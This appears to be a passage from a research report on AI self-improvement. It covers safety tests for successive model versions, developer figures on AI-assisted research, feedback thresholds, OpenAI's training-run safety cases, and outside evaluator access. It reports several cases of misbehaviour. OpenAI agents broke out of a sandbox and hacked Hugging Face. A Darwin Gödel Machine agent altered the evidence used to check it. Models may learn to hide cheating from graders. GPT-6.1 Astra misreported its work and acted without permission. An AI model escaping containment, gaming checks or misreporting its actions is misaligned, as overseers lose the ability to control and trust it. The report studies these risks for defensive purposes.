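The refund agent is a small example of this disagreement. It adjusted to feedback from users, as Silver and Sutton recommend, and so learned to give away the company's money. Also measuring the cost of refunds could have corrected this, which supports Silver and Sutton's idea of combining several measures. But the company would first have had to notice the problem, and there may be no comparable measure for a harm that users don't see. Byrnes is mainly concerned with future agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning,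 and experiments on today's language models can't settle how those agents would behave.

### A promotion test with a safety condition

A developer using a promotion threshold like AlphaGo Zero's could also require each candidate to pass a safety test. Shao and colleagues recommend this kind of check in their checklist for self-evolving agents, along with records of every change and a reliable way to return to an earlier version. To guard against gradual decline, the test would need several features that a match for playing strength doesn't need.

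Each new version has to be tested against a fixed safety standard as well as against its predecessor. Suppose a rule allows each version to be up to 2% less safe than the one before. If each is 1% less safe, every version passes, but after 50 generations safety has fallen by about 40%. If the rule also prohibits any version from being more than 5% less safe than the original, the sixth generation fails.

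The test must also be large enough to detect the loss the developer cares about. Suppose a system's share of safe answers falls from 64% to 63%. A tester would need nearly 29,000 requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a fall from 64% to 59% would take about 1,200 for each version. HarmBench has only 400 requests, so a tester using it would miss a five-point fall more than half the time. These figures assume that each version answers different requests. If both answer the same ones, fewer are usually enough.

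The test requests need to change in every round. In the Gemma study, only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks that worked on one generation also worked on another, so a developer who reused last year's successful attacks would wrongly find almost every new model safe. KataGo's defences also seemed stronger than they were when researchers tested them only against old attackers. Reusing one test also lets the self-improvement loop select versions that happen to do well on its questions, even if the loop never trains on them.

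When a safety test uses new requests, a lower score may only mean that they are harder than last year's. The candidate, the current version and the original should therefore all answer the same new set. If they answer 80%, 84% and 85% of the requests safely, respectively, the candidate scores five points below the original. Attackers should also train against the candidate, because attacks developed against the original may miss weaknesses that appeared later.

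The choice of measure can also change the result. In the Gemma study, counting every answer that wasn't a refusal as harmful made the attacks look two to three times as successful as they were. Small differences in set-up matter too. Before any evolution, Shao and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 36.3% of RedCode-Gen requests in one experiment and 46.3% in another. The developer must therefore test every version under the same conditions, and should test usefulness separately so that a candidate can't pass by refusing everything.

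A rejected candidate must not simply carry on training from the same weights, as rejected candidates did in AlphaGo Zero. The developer would have to return to a saved version or repair the candidate and test it again with new requests. As with repeated promotion matches, each further attempt gives an unsafe candidate another chance to pass by luck.

Finally, the test has to cover everything that can change, because AFlow's agent lost most of its refusals without any change to its weights. The June 2026 survey describes a check that covered too little. It reports tests of 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent framework built around self-evolution, that used the agent's own updates to make a harmful change permanent. All 40 changes persisted in the tests, and the framework's security scanner blocked only one attack on that route.

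## What developers report about AI systems that help build their successors

Outside researchers can retrain a small model and compare it with the earlier version, but they depend mostly on developers' reports for the leading commercial models. Those developers now describe a broader loop than self-play, in which AI systems write code and run experiments that help develop the next model.

### Self-play and evolutionary search at the leading developers

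OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks generated by GPT-Red, a clear case of self-play contributing to a leading model. The disclosure covers only resistance to planted instructions, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI also uses self-play to teach its models mathematics or programming. Companies may use self-play or population-based training without disclosing it.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies selection to programs instead of networks. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the search builds on the versions that score well. Chen and colleagues count it among the systems whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. For example, a faster program for training networks can help Google build the next model, which may then propose better changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine also edits programs, but it directly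 edits the agent that makes the changes.

Chen and colleagues sort such loops by who approves the improvements. In some, a person reviews every change. In others, an automatic score drives the improvement, while people audit the results and decide what gets deployed. In a closed loop, the system makes, checks and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all the research they surveyed falls in the second group.

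### How much of the work AI systems do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside the companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have released. The table adds Anthropic's figure for merged code (code accepted into the company's software) and a chart of OpenAI's spending that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog.

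| Company | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | share of merged code written by Claude | – | over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic | lines of code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | about 8 times as many (second quarter of 2026) |
| Anthropic | research decisions on which Claude beat human researchers | 50% (models from 2025) | 64% (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
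| OpenAI | share of research compute spent on running coding models internally | early 2026 level | 100 times as large (July 2026) |
| OpenAI | median researcher's daily spending on coding agents | near $0 (February 2026) | about $600 (late August 2026) |

All five figures come from the companies, and most measure activity instead of progress. An engineer who merges eight times as many lines may be merging longer code for the same result. OpenAI's spending shows that researchers find the agents worth using, but it doesn't measure how much they discover with them. The spending rose abruptly from about $150 a day in July, and Willison guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

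The comparison of research decisions comes closer to measuring useful work. But Chen and colleagues report that Anthropic itself describes its systems as much further along in carrying out research than in choosing which problems matter. Chen and colleagues use the stages of automation from Anthropic's account but decline to treat the account as evidence.

Estimates of how AI affects productivity vary widely. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Both figures depend on people's judgments of their own work. A 2025 study of experienced software developers measured productivity directly and found that AI tools lowered it, although those tools were much weaker than today's.

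METR has also run a test that doesn't rely on opinions, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, an average gain of about 4.4% per step. From interviews and a model's estimates, METR calculated that each further 1% gain took people roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500, though it stressed that this figure is very uncertain.

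Six AI models then worked independently on the same task, with a budget of up to $10,000. At the rate people had achieved, that much money would buy a gain of about 4%. The Decoder reports that AI agents have so far made only small contributions. The models started from a version that people had already heavily optimised, so further gains were hard to find.

AI systems have done far better at reproducing research than at extending it. In CORE-Bench, a system receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic notes that success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. A reproduced result is much easier to check than a new idea because the correct answer is already known.

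### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

AI systems can help build their successors without making progress faster and faster, because each new discovery may be harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask when AI would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers, the computing power and other outside inputs stay the same. Their condition is

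r × e × c > 1.

The first factor, r, measures how much more efficient training methods become when research effort increases. A method that needs a third as much computation to reach the same capability is three times as efficient. The factor e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The last factor, c, converts efficiency back into capability.

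They estimate r at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate c at about 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index. The product exceeds 1 if e is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

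Nobody has measured e directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. If AI gave engineers no clear benefit then and makes them four times as productive now, the gain is about 9% per point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. At that rate, a 1% improvement in efficiency would eventually lead to a further 0.56%, which would lead to another 0.32%, and so on. The total gain would level off at about 2.3%.

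This estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineers' labour is only one part of research, which also needs computing power for experiments. But they also think e has been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate its current value.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which the efficiency of the whole training process rises tenfold each year rather than threefold. If research effort still triples, r becomes about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. Using an estimate of 2.5-fold growth for the first stage of training at the largest scale raises the threshold to about 18%. The conclusion that AI progress is not yet sustaining itself therefore depends on which published growth rate one uses.

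Two METR staff members helped write the paper, and in a METR note (2026) they call the calculation very loose and a first draft. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and they want developers to release more data. One large gap in the data is how much each company spends on running AI models for research.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, which exceeds 1 when small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. In this model, the speed of progress doesn't show whether the number exceeds 1, because the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can also be fast when it hasn't.

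An acceleration may also stall if AI improves only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can reduce the cost of only the second. Cutting that cost to a tenth lowers the total from $100 million to $55 million, but no further improvement can bring the total below $50 million. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to verify, which are also the kind AlphaEvolve works on. They think a narrow acceleration in such tasks is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

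The narrow kind could be a problem for safety. A company can measure a program's speed in minutes, but it may need months to find out whether a model respects limits in unfamiliar situations. If AI speeds up work that is quick to measure more than it speeds up this kind of safety testing, developers will have more new models to check and less time for each.

### Safety cases for training runs

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had kept the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and later concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone. On 28 September, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run for a leading model.

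Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a complete, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries use similar documents. OpenAI describes the safety case as a goal to work towards and says it is difficult to make one as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

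The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines, under which developers should check training tasks for flaws, using both AI agents and people, and adjust the graders so that a model loses reward when it exploits a task. Developers should also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which training must stop.

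The automatic graders should not have access to the model's written reasoning. If a grader penalised a model for writing that it planned to cheat, training could teach the model to cheat without writing it down. Monitors that read the reasoning would then lose their best evidence. The Darwin Gödel Machine's cheating agent exposed the same problem, since the system under selection could alter the evidence used to check it.

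Other guidelines are for cases where training fails to prevent bad behaviour. OpenAI recommends that developers attack their own sandboxes with partly trained models, keep records that agents can't alter, and use live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply when staff or customers use the finished model. But much of the help that models give in building their successors comes at that stage, when employees use one model to write code for the next.

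OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, extends the checks to later stages. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI trains its leading models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to escape from the systems that contain them. It also monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

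These are a developer's descriptions of its own safeguards. They don't compare training runs with and without the new rules, so they don't show how much the rules reduce misbehaviour.

### Thresholds that apply to every developer

A company that stops to repair a model may fall behind one that doesn't. OpenAI says that pausing training and testing of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed common rules, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Each developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed an agreed level of capability. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the rules.

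OpenAI wants to base the levels on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and on other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. On its own, it might therefore miss much of what a model learns from self-play on mathematics or programming. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but InfoCom reports that outsiders can't verify the figures because they come from the company's internal code.

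### A new version that was less aligned than the old one

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it behaved worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The new model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission more often, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

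A score for finished tasks can leave out whether a model asks permission, and here that habit weakened from one version to the next. The internal tests detected the decline because they measured it separately. OpenAI hopes to return to the same base model and repeat the reinforcement learning, so the next version would not continue from the weights that failed, whereas AlphaGo Zero's training continued from the weights of rejected candidates.

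However, the case doesn't show that competition caused the decline. In these accounts, OpenAI hasn't said whether GPT-6.1 Astra learned through self-play or selection among rival models, and two releases can differ in data, rewards, training length and much else. The productivity figures have the same problem because they combine the effects of better models, more computing power and new working habits.

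To isolate the effect of competition, a developer would have to train several copies of one base model by self-play and several more copies on the same problems without self-play, using the same amount of computation. The developer would then give all the copies the same safety tests. A similar experiment with population-based training would compare copying the winners with copying learners at random. OpenAI and Anthropic have the means to run such experiments, but none of the figures above comes from one.

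### Giving outsiders access to the training

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements that let four outside evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, see some of the material its own researchers use, including partly trained models, source code and training data. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's earlier pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

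Apollo's assignment is the most relevant to training loops. Over four months, a team of six will examine four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Testing the first claim requires looking at what the training rewarded, which outsiders usually can't do with a finished model.

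Apollo plans to publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.
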